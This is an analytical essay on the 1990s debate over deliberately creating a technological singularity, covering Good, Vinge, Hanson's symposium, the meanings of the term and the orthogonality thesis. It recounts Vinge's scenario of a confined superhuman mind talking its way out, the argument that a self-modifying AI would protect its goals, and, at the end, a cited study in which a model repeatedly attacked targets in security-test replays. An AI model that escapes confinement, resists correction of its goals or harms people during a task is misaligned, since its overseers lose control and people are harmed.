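# Whether to bring about a technological singularity on purpose, and whether physics allows one

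## The people and texts of the 1990s debate

A technological singularity is the transformation that some writers expect once people create intelligence greater than their own. They reason that technology comes from intelligence, so a greater intelligence would produce new technology faster, including the technology for making still greater intelligence, and change would soon be faster than at any time in human history. In the 1990s a small group of philosophers, programmers, scientists and science-fiction writers debated this prospect, often on a single email list. Some wanted to bring the singularity about on purpose, and soon. Others feared it or doubted that such acceleration was possible.

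### Good's argument of 1965

The core of the idea was already about thirty years old. The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The passage that later writers kept quoting has three steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
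2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. The better machines could do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits Good with the first clear statement of the hypothesis, but ends his quotation just before that condition. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the idea earlier, in a paper Good wrote in 1959, and cites Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers.

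The second step follows almost directly from the definition, but the third does not. A machine might well design a better successor, and the successor a better one again, while each improvement was smaller than the last or took longer to find. That would be progress without an explosion. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but does not affect the argument. His guess that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better.

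### The extropians

Transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, took up Good's idea most eagerly. One branch called itself the extropians. In 1988 Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, founded the journal *Extropy* with T. O. Morrow, a fellow graduate student. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index to the journal, lists 17 issues up to 1996, with contributors including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Nick Szabo. More and his colleagues then set up the Extropy Institute. Bostrom dates its founding to 1992, while the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates it to 1990 and the extropians' email list to 1991.

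Bostrom thinks the list probably did more than the Institute's conferences. Many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the middle of the decade. He says the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best were well ahead of anything in print on the implications of future technology. The archive behind *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* now holds about 256,000 messages from 20 years.

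Extropians cared about greater intelligence because nearly everything else they wanted seemed to depend on it. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) set out their aims: more intelligence and wisdom, an indefinite lifespan, expansion into space, and an end to the biological and political limits on what a person can become. More regarded humanity as a transitional stage and hoped to speed up the move to the next one. Someone who hopes never to die has a personal stake in whether the decisive technologies arrive in thirty years or in a hundred.

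In the *Principles*, More also contrasted "practical optimism" with faith, by which he meant waiting for God, the state or extraterrestrials to solve human problems. A reader who accepted this would not wait passively for a singularity either. But he also favoured developing powerful technologies carefully and cautiously, and he rejected central control by experts. An extropian could therefore use the *Principles* to argue for hurry or for care, but hardly for a government ban.

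Outsiders noticed the extropians' politics first. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper the *Observer*, presented them as a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult whose members wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. More (1997), replying to Bostrom on the list, denied that libertarianism had ever been part of what defines an extropian. In his later history, however, Bostrom wrote that the early movement had a clear libertarian flavour and that More afterwards moved away from libertarianism.

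### Four ideas the debate took for granted

Superintelligence means a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. A superintelligence could be a machine, an altered human or a combination of the two.

Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer. In Bostrom's description, researchers would first scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. They would then reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. Finally, they would run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If it worked, the person's memory and personality would carry on as software, in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would have survived.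 Uploading appealed to people in the singularity debate because an upload on faster hardware would think faster than any brain, and its makers could copy the brain without first understanding how it produces thought.

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for an AI that starts below human level and improves its own design. Each version helps produce the next. This requires less of the builders than Good's proposal did, because they don't have to build a human-level AI themselves. They need a program that is good enough at improving programs, and it would reach human level if the improvements kept coming.

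Molecular nanotechnology means machines that build things atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler made the case for it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Coal and diamond differ only in how their atoms are arranged, so a device that could place atoms at will could turn one into the other, and could make computers, medicines or weapons from cheap raw material. Many in the debate expected such devices within decades. Bostrom thought that either superintelligence or nanotechnology would fairly soon lead to the other. By 2005 he was reporting that nanotechnology had become a multibillion-dollar business, but that little of it resembled Drexler's plan. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley held that non-biological assemblers are impossible. Bostrom replied that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, and that the open questions were how hard assemblers would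 be to build and how long it would take.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) gave the debate its name and its timetable. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, prepared the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge fixed his prediction to specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

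He saw four routes to it:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between computers and their users might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

The number of routes justifies only part of the extra confidence Vinge drew from it. By his own account, the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would have hurt all three. He also based his predicted date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware.

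Vinge used an analogy to describe how fast things would then move. Animals mostly adapt to problems at the speed of natural selection. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such trials much faster than we can would be ahead of us by a similar margin. Vinge acknowledged that he had only analogies to rely on.

In discussing whether the singularity can be avoided, Vinge first allowed that it might never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the practicality of thinking machines. It was also unclear how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in 1992, most participants put hardware equal to a brain ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave the machines of the day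 ten orders of magnitude short. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate such complex design work. The result would look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress.

Vernor Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, it would happen, even if governments were terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets there first.

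Vinge first rejected two proposals for guiding the singularity. One was Drexler's idea of confining a superhuman machine and using its results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. This example assumes only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running fast. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, and he doubted that even a thousand years of sped-up dog thought would produce one human insight. The other proposal was to build rules of conduct into the machine. Vinge expected that rules strict enough for safety would make the machine plainly less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

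He thought people could still influence how the singularity started, since they would be the ones to initiate it. Even the largest avalanche begins with something small, he wrote, though it may be hard to tell which nudge is the right one. He suggested putting more effort into intelligence amplification, which uses computers and networks to extend human thought. His examples ranged from mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments to direct links between nerves and silicon. He thought this would be easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

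Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was also safer, but he conceded that he could not. One reader of his draft warned that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, and that a mind built from scratch might be gentler. He therefore thought that people could affect how the singularity begins, but that they didn't know which beginning would be best. He considered human extinction a possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening one.

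### Hanson's symposium of 1998

Five years later the essay had many admirers, but conversations about it tended to wander off topic. Robin Hanson, an economist who was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, sought a more critical examination in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) by inviting 34 people to comment. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), his notice to the Extropians list, set a limit of 1,500 words. Thirteen people wrote comments, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, Vinge, the commenters and anyone else who wished to join debated on the list.

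Eight of the thirteen deserve an introduction:

- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association that year
- Robin Hanson himself, who brought the economics of growth to the subject
- Max More, the founder of the extropian movement
- Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden and a regular on the list
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI and the singularity's most ardent advocate there
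- Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing
- David Brin, an American science-fiction novelist
- Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on the singularity, *The Spike*, in 1997

Hanson also invited Good, Drexler, Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, but none of them sent a comment. The critical examination therefore came largely from the extropians' own circle and from science-fiction writers, and Hanson had to supply most of the economics himself.

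Vinge had described the world after the singularity as unknowable, but in his reply he softened this to "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson said he was mostly satisfied on that point and turned to the question of timing. On 16 September, ten days into the discussion, Vinge reduced his position to two claims in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a message that Hanson forwarded to the list. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that the progress it brings would be harder to understand than past advances. These claims are much more modest than his 1993 essay, and neither covers how fast the change would come, which was the part that an economist or a physicist could most readily test.

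### Two separate questions

Throughout the debate, participants argued about two questions, often at the same time. The first was whether anyone should try to bring about a singularity. The answer depends on values and risk: what a greater intelligence would do, who would be harmed by a mistake, and whether waiting is more dangerous than acting. The second was whether a singularity could happen, which depends on how much computation matter can support, how long growth can continue, and whether each improvement in intelligence makes the next one easier.

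A person's view on whether physics allows a singularity does not determine their view on whether to pursue one, or the reverse. Yudkowsky thought that the singularity could happen and that people should hurry it along. Vinge thought it was coming and wished he could view it from a thousand years away. Max More wanted to become a superintelligence himself but doubted that the sudden break would ever occur. The two questions are still connected in one way. If Vinge was right that competition will produce a singularity wherever physics permits one, nobody can decide whether it happens, and the argument over deliberate pursuit is only about when, how and under whose control.

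## What the word singularity was taken to mean

Both questions depend on what counts as a singularity, and in 1998 the people debating it used the word in several senses. A proof that computers cannot get faster without limit would rule out a singularity in only some of those senses.

### Bostrom's list and Sandberg's

In his comment for Hanson's symposium, Bostrom separated three claims:

- Verticality is the claim that technological change will at some point become extremely fast, so that a graph of progress against time looks almost vertical.
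- Superintelligence is the claim that people will create minds greater than human ones.
- Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards. It goes further than the remark that we know little about it now.

Bostrom took Vinge to believe all three, but could not tell whether all three belonged to Vinge's definition. If superintelligence arrived and change was very fast, but people had foreseen the results fairly well, we could say either that no singularity had happened, or that one had happened and Vinge was wrong about what it is like. Bostrom granted that the choice is purely verbal, but wanted it settled so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

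Superintelligence could be true without Verticality. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model, which it traces to Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence improves at a constant rate from a very low start. People barely notice the difference between one subhuman machine and another, so for a long time nothing seems to happen. Then the machines pass through the narrow range of human ability and exceed it, which astonishes observers even though progress never sped up.

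Sandberg had a list of his own by 1998, and Broderick passed it on to the symposium:

- The Transcension is a change in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable, through augmentation or uploading.
- The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress that follows an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
- The Wall, or prediction horizon, is the date after which we cannot predict or understand much, because events have become too strange.

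Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas. It is so overwhelming that discussions tended to end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about such a world, much as believers appeal to the will of God. He also thought the idea made people feel helpless.

Neither list includes the word's mathematical meaning. A finite-time singularity is growth that reaches infinity at a definite date. Suppose an economy takes eight years to double, then four, then two, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The doubling times add up to sixteen years, so by the end of the sixteenth year the economy would have doubled infinitely many times. Exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, never reaches infinity.

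| What the claim is | Bostrom | Sandberg | Relation to a finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change becomes extremely fast | Verticality | No separate entry | The closest match, but very fast change can stay finite |
| Minds greater than human appear | Superintelligence | Part of the Transcension | None: they could appear during steady growth |
| Nobody can foresee what follows | Unpredictability | The Wall, and part of the Transcension | A metaphor only: the old model stops giving answers |
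| Progress passes its peak speed | No entry | The Inflexion Point | Nearly the opposite: the peak speed is finite |

The Inflexion Point is unlike the other meanings, and Yudkowsky disliked it. An early Extropian FAQ had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest. On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from it. His earlier *Singularity Analysis* (1998) had listed three possible outcomes of a runaway in machine intelligence: it might continue forever, reach infinity in finite time, or die out unimaginably far above the human level. He called anything that died out lower a mere Inflexion Point. But growth that levels off at any height has an inflexion point, so his third outcome has one too. It differs from the cases he dismissed only in how high it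 goes, and he gave no figure for that.

In his 2007 post, he also explained why mixing the senses leads to mistakes. He sorted the discussion into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. Their moderate forms support one another, but their strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer hardware to forecast the year 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which the strong Event Horizon view denies. The forecaster also assumes that progress will follow the same trend after machines take over the research, which contradicts the Intelligence Explosion view.

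The word kept gaining meanings. Sandberg counted nine in his 2009 paper and complained that its mathematical sound had led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Some later writers stopped using the term. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside the "miscellaneous notions" that go by the name. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, reports that AI alignment researchers now seldom use it.

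### What Vinge meant by it

In 1998, replying to three of the commenters, Vinge agreed that his version of the singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, had remarked that a simple "resistive term", some friction in the system, makes any singularity finite. Peter McCluskey wanted a new name because the mathematical overtones encouraged apocalyptic thinking. Vinge conceded that this was probably the term's greatest weakness, and said he liked McCluskey's alternative, "the transcendence".

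Vinge explained the metaphor to Broderick, writing that a singularity in general relativity is a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He repeated the point in a conference talk (Vinge, 2005), saying that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regular property disappears, and that nothing there has to be infinite. For example, the graph of the absolute-value function has a sharp corner at zero, where it has no slope, but the function's value there is zero.

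Benford's point about friction therefore does not count against Vinge's claim, though it would count against anyone who took the curve literally. It also leaves open how fast the change would be, and Hanson thought the speed Vinge expected was the radical part of his view. Hanson wrote on 7 September that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines and a barely imaginable world might come about if our descendants kept improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge expected the same transformation within a few years of the first superhuman machine. The only support he had offered was his analogy with evolution, and he had called Verticality a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence.

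Vinge's two claims of 16 September were that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that its progress would be harder to understand. Neither claim was about speed. For planning, he distinguished three cases: no singularity, a hard take-off and a soft take-off. Take-off means the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability. It is hard if it takes hours to months and soft if it takes years to decades. If he had to bet, his first choice would be a very hard take-off. His second was no singularity, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large systems.

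Hanson had hoped to focus the discussion on one definite concept, but he gave up within the hour. In his answer, one of the fifteen posts he later selected from the debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come when superhumans do. Vinge held dramatic opinions about timing and speed, but they were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought him unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them.

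The complaint is fair as far as the two claims go. Both are consistent with a transition that took two centuries or a weekend, so no observation of speed could count against them. The charge that Vinge offered no defence at all is less fair, since the analogy with evolution is a defence of a kind, though it gives no rate. Anyone who wanted to test the speed of a singularity therefore had to take a claim about its speed from somebody else or construct one.

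### Whether anyone could foresee what comes after

Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that science-fiction authors felt "an opaque wall across the future". His favourite comparison was that we would understand superhuman minds about as well as a goldfish understands us.

Hanson replied that understanding depends on crossing a threshold, whereas the comparison assumes that no creature can understand those more capable than itself. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly about anything, and that humans crossed the threshold when they acquired general language. Even quite stupid computer programs, he argued, can handle almost any idea if somebody explains it in enough detail. A single person can cope with only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that no member does. So he saw no reason why people could not grasp the general nature of much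 more capable minds, even if that took concepts nobody has yet developed.

Damien Sullivan, another commenter, supported this with an argument from computer science. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can. If the universe contains nothing beyond computation, a superior mind would be faster and have more memory than ours, but it would not differ in kind, the way a computer differs from a wristwatch.

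Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer. He held to the strong claim by intuition, but said that over five or ten years he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. The conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being, with the processes beneath it supplying extraordinarily good intuition. The only claim Vinge defended without hesitation was the mild one, that progress would be less knowable than before.

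Hanson and Sullivan make the stronger argument about what people could understand in principle, but it doesn't settle what people could predict. If a human committee needs a thousand years to follow a superhuman plan, it will understand the plan far too late to do anything about it.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, asked how much one can predict without understanding. Insects do not understand people or anything else, but their behaviour has a model of the world built into it, which lets a butterfly find flowers and avoid predators. Finney argued that the fair test is whether this model works on humans at the level of detail the insect needs, and often it does. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people with nets, and lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have prospered in human company for thousands of years. People might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour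 while missing nearly everything in posthuman thought.

The example refutes the claim that a lesser creature can predict nothing about a greater one, but it is less comforting than Finney made it sound. Natural selection adapted insects to living around humans over many generations, by killing the ones whose behaviour did not work. People facing a superintelligence for the first time would have no such history. A butterfly's model of humans also leaves out farming and insecticide, which matter more to its survival than the man with the net.

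Nielsen questioned this standard. He wrote that calling an event predictable means only that we do not give every possible outcome the same probability. For example, nobody could be certain before the 1996 American presidential election that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Under this definition, total ignorance of the world after a singularity would be a strange condition in which no future was more likely than any other.

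Physics alone is enough to rule that out. Nielsen noted that even a dominant AI could probably not send signals faster than light, and that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. The second result dates from 1982, though it follows from facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Known physics may imply many more such limits that nobody has found yet. Nielsen conceded that his examples were not the most interesting ones, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about politics, society or economics after a singularity.

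Bostrom went further, predicting that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spreads through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several independent agents were competing, economic reasoning should predict part of their behaviour, and that the first superintelligence might well share human values because people would create it. He suggested that the future contains a small number of "tracks", one for each value likely to be influential at the time, and that on each track matter would gradually take whatever form best served that value.

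All this depends on assumptions about what the new minds want and how they are organised. When Hanson offered the list a mathematical paper in July as proof that such predictions were possible, Dan Clemmensen answered that its assumptions on those points were reasonable but unsupported. The same objection applies to Bostrom's tracks. Bostrom also acknowledged that it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter best serves a given value, or to imagine living in the result.

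Yudkowsky's 2007 post contains the sharpest statement of the opposing view. On this view, a person must play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, so lesser minds cannot predict the actions of a superhuman one. The premise is nearly right, but the conclusion is too broad. A spectator who cannot foresee a single move can still be confident that Deep Blue will beat an ordinary club player. The spectator needs to know only the machine's goal and its skill, and both are easy to learn in chess. The goal of a superintelligence is harder to know, and if its makers don't know it, they can predict very little from being sure that the machine will succeed.

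### If nothing can be foreseen, nothing can be steered

Bostrom had a practical reason for resisting Unpredictability. His argument runs as follows:

1. A person has reason to steer the singularity only if some present action makes a good outcome likelier than another action would.
2. If Unpredictability is true, nobody can tell how present actions affect the world afterwards.
3. So if it is true, nobody has reason to try to make the singularity happen in a desirable way.

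Someone who accepts the strong claim cannot favor one route to superintelligence over another on the grounds that it leads to a better world. Their only remaining reasons concern the time before the event. They might want a delay, for instance, to enjoy more years of a life whose value they already know. This does not show that Unpredictability is false, since the future may be unforeseeable even if that is inconvenient.

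Vinge did not follow the strong claim in practice. His call for more work on intelligence amplification makes sense only if the way a singularity begins has some foreseeable effect on how it ends. In 1998 he wrote that if there is to be a soft take-off, speculation about superhumans is a matter of life and death. All of this is compatible with the mild claim, because planning can still be useful when the future is harder to understand, even though it is less reliable.

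### Sullivan's claim that it has already happened

On 13 September Sullivan argued that superhuman intelligence has long existed in firms and markets. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or the program Excel, yet companies design such things. A chief executive has only a human consciousness, but makes decisions that draw on a superhuman amount of earlier work by others. Vinge had wondered what would happen when minds can merge, divide and change size. Sullivan answered that Silicon Valley firms do this constantly, and that language, writing, money and law made it possible.

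He concluded that direct links between brains would transform individuals' lives and perhaps what it means to be human. Above the individual level, costs would fall and cooperation might become more reliable, but the kind of process would stay the same. In the extreme case, people might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist recorded a modest rise in national product.

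Whether he was right depends on the sense of the word. Firms do not show Verticality, because the world economy has grown over decades and centuries. They do not clearly count as superintelligences either. A company can build an airliner that no engineer could build alone, but it still relies on one person's brain, working at the ordinary speed, for a single difficult insight. Firms also lack the repeated self-improvement in Good's argument, because they have designed better tools and ways of organising people but have left the brains that do the thinking much as they were.

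Vinge's two claims hold up less well. If superhuman intelligence is understood loosely, it would already exist, and a hunter-gatherer might well find modern progress qualitatively less understandable than any earlier change. Vinge was partly sympathetic to this view. He had himself used the business corporation as a model for posthuman life, and he recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought this version of the singularity had happened centuries before.

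Another list member, Michael Lorrey, drew the more general conclusion that the singularity always lies ahead, because it is the limit of what an observer can imagine and recedes as the observer becomes more capable. Vinge agreed that someone who had become greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He kept the stronger word because he expected a change about as large as that from a chimpanzee to a human, and because "horizon" suggests that the person walking towards it stays the same. He pointed out that an embryo becomes a child, but few would describe the child as an enhanced embryo. His reply gives a reason to expect a greater change than firms and markets have brought, but that reason rests on what he thought likely and is not part of either of his two claims.

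### What a physical limit could refute

A literal finite-time singularity is the easiest kind to criticize. Sandberg notes that physical limits on how much information a region of space can hold, though extremely high, rule out infinite storage. But few people, if any, ever expected infinite progress. The one possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler, who placed it at the end of a collapsing universe. An equation that goes to infinity at a critical date can still describe the preceding decades well. Sandberg quotes with approval the view that such an equation is a sign of an abrupt change of regime, which the equation itself cannot describe.

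A limit on how fast matter can compute is useful against Verticality only if we know how high the limit is. If matter could compute a million times faster than a brain but no faster, the growth curve could never become vertical, but the people living through the climb would hardly notice the difference. A limit would refute Superintelligence only if it were close to what human brains already do. Any limit at all would support The Inflexion Point, because growth must slow down before it reaches a ceiling.

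Physics bears on unpredictability in the opposite way from the other meanings, because every limit physicists establish is something we know about the world after a singularity. Physics therefore counts against the strong claim that such knowledge is impossible. It has no bearing on the mild claim that progress will be harder to understand, or on whether a person who went through the Transcension would still be the same person.

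## Whether a greater intelligence would know what is good

In 1998 Yudkowsky, still a teenager, argued in his comment for Hanson's symposium that people do not need to predict or direct superintelligent minds, because such minds would know better than we do what ought to happen. He therefore thought our inability to foresee what a superintelligence would do was hardly a reason not to build one. Nobody else at the symposium argued so directly for creating a singularity on purpose. Yudkowsky abandoned the argument within five years.

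### The argument of 1998

Yudkowsky began with a warning that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether the new minds would improve human beings or take them apart for spare atoms. If it came to a choice between them and us, he would side with them. His reasons come to five steps:

1. Moral questions have true answers, which do not depend on who is asking.
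2. A greater intelligence is better than people are at finding those answers.
3. A mind that finds them will act on them.
4. It will have the power to carry them out.
5. So people who do not know the ultimate good should create a greater intelligence, as the best interim goal.

He covered the middle three steps in one sentence, writing that superintelligences would be better than people at working out what is ultimately good, "more likely to be influenced by it", and better able to make it happen. He went on to say that if the new minds exterminated you, they would have reasons so compelling that you would agree to die once you were as intelligent as they are. For that he needed "will be influenced" rather than "more likely to be", because a mind that was only more likely than a human to do right might still kill everyone for a bad reason.

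He also argued that any rational objection to the new minds would occur to them too, and that they would then change their behavior, leave or switch themselves off.

Yudkowsky admitted that all this assumes morality is a matter of truth. If it is instead an arbitrary product of evolution that varies with the observer, he "could be suicidally wrong", although he thought immortality and godhood might be worth the risk.

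### Whether moral questions have true answers

Moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks, has many defenders. Yudkowsky offered little support for it in 1998. He observed that the truth usually turns out to be objective, external to us and unintuitive. That describes physics fairly, but the dispute is over whether ethics resembles physics.

He had another argument, which he thought would work even on someone who doubted moral realism. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several posts about his own mistakes that he published in September 2008. Suppose that life has a meaning with probability p, and that if it has none, every outcome has the same value, c. The expected value of an action is then:

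p × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × c

The second term is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare actions. We can therefore act as though life certainly has a meaning, even if we doubt it and don't know what the meaning is. Humans have argued about it for 2,500 years without settling it, so it is sensible to build a superintelligence and let it find out. Someone who objects that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must believe either that doing so is right, or that nothing is right or wrong, in which case building the machine is not wrong either.

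The algebra is correct, and it makes no difference whether c is 0 or 100. The weak point is the assumption that all outcomes are equally good if life has no objective meaning. People would still have wishes, and most of them wish not to be killed. Suppose creating a superintelligence gains 10 units if moral truth exists and loses 10 units, measured by what people want, if it does not. Building one is then a good bet only if p is above one half. Leaving people's wishes out gives them a weight of zero, and the argument includes no reason for that weight, even if a critic objects to putting wishes and moral truth on one scale.

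Yudkowsky warned that he was working from memory and could not bear to reread his old writings. But his 1998 comment supports his recollection. It makes the same argument, that rational goals, even hypothetical ones, take precedence over arbitrary ones.

His dilemma about extinction also leaves out a case. Wiping out humanity might be wrong, and the machine might do it anyway.

### Whether a greater intelligence would find the answers

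Yudkowsky gave his best support for this step later. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, a manifesto for people who want a singularity and work to bring it about, looked back at earlier generations and at his own past selves. He concluded that nearly all of them would have got the deepest questions wrong, because they lacked arguments that somebody discovered afterwards. He thought that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be found, and that a more capable mind would find them. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls a simpler version from his teens. Anyone who thought intelligence had nothing to do with ethics should try explaining the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In that game each of two players does better by betraying the other, yet both end up worse off if both do it.)

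Intelligence helps resolve moral disagreements that are really about facts. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes an imaginary planet where which side of the road to drive on is a violently political issue. The Dexters want everyone on the right, and the Sinisters want everyone on the left. Both parties ultimately want fewer deaths, so a mind that knew which side caused fewer accidents could settle the matter. This works only because the parties share an aim. If one party cared about deaths and the other about obeying a sacred text, the accident figures would not settle their dispute.

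A deeper difficulty is that the mind would need some idea of what to look for. In a later post, *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky asked what the word "should" can mean to someone who knows nothing about morality, not even how to learn about it. A more capable mathematician proves more theorems, but in mathematics people had already agreed on what counts as a proof. A mind with no starting point could not recognise "the good", however fast it searched. If its makers supply the starting point, the result depends on what they supply.

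Intelligence can also make an error harder to correct. Yudkowsky came to think that his parents had been more intelligent than he was at eleven, but had used their intelligence to defend a religion he had already seen through. He found the same fault in himself. He was skilled at refuting other people's arguments but did not apply that skill to his own position, where it would have revealed the gap. A superintelligence might not have this bias, but its makers would have to ensure that, because intelligence alone did not remove it in the people he describes.

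### From knowing what is right to doing it

Bostrom rejected this step in his comment for the same symposium. He called it a mistake to think that a being will "revolt" and take up some worthy goal as soon as it is intelligent enough. At most that is a law of human psychology, and a superintelligence need not have one. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he thought it would be odd for somebody to choose to build it.

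In 1998 Bostrom found this mostly reassuring. If intelligence does not supply goals, the makers do, and a superintelligence will have its makers' values unless they make a serious mistake. He also thought it would not change its most fundamental values later. Yudkowsky, after changing his mind, explained why with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't now want people killed. A mind that can rewrite itself has the same reason to leave its goals alone. But this makes a mistake more serious, since an AI that started with the wrong goal would protect it.

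In a 2012 paper, Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without asking what a giant insect would find attractive. Someone who expects moral truth to move every mind may be making the same mistake.

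Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny on that definition, though a critic can complain that it follows mostly from the definition. He also made it compatible with moral realism. Even if moral truths exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is only that such a planner is possible, not that an AI built by people would have any particular probability of turning out that way.

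In a 2010 article on the singularity, David Chalmers traced the underlying philosophical disagreement to Hume and Kant. On Hume's view, reason does not choose our ends, so a mind could have any values, however rational it was. On Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a mind that reasoned well enough would hold them. Chalmers thought that if Kant was right, an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality. But this assumes that intelligence goes together with rationality, and rationality with morality, and he noted that either assumption might be false.

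A Kantian can fairly say that Bostrom's planner is clever but not fully rational, since it never asks whether its goal is worth pursuing. This may be correct, but it does not protect anyone from the planner. If being rational requires moral insight, builders have to ask whether their machine will be rational in that sense, and they cannot infer this from its skill at planning.

Yudkowsky's later diagnosis of his own mistake is close to Hume's view. He had thought of "should" as something that would compel any mind that worked out what it should do. He had then assumed, without noticing, that an argument that could compel every possible mind would support what humans mean by "right". Even if such an argument existed, it might compel every mind to do something horrible.

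Humans often do what they believe to be wrong, so in the only minds we know well, knowing what is good does not ensure doing it. There is also some evidence from AI. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in simulated replays of a security test that had gone wrong (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute). The model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. This shows that a system's right answer to a moral question is poor evidence of what it will do, though it is not a clear case of a model doing what it believed to be wrong, because the model's reasoning during the task frequently treated the targets as simulated.

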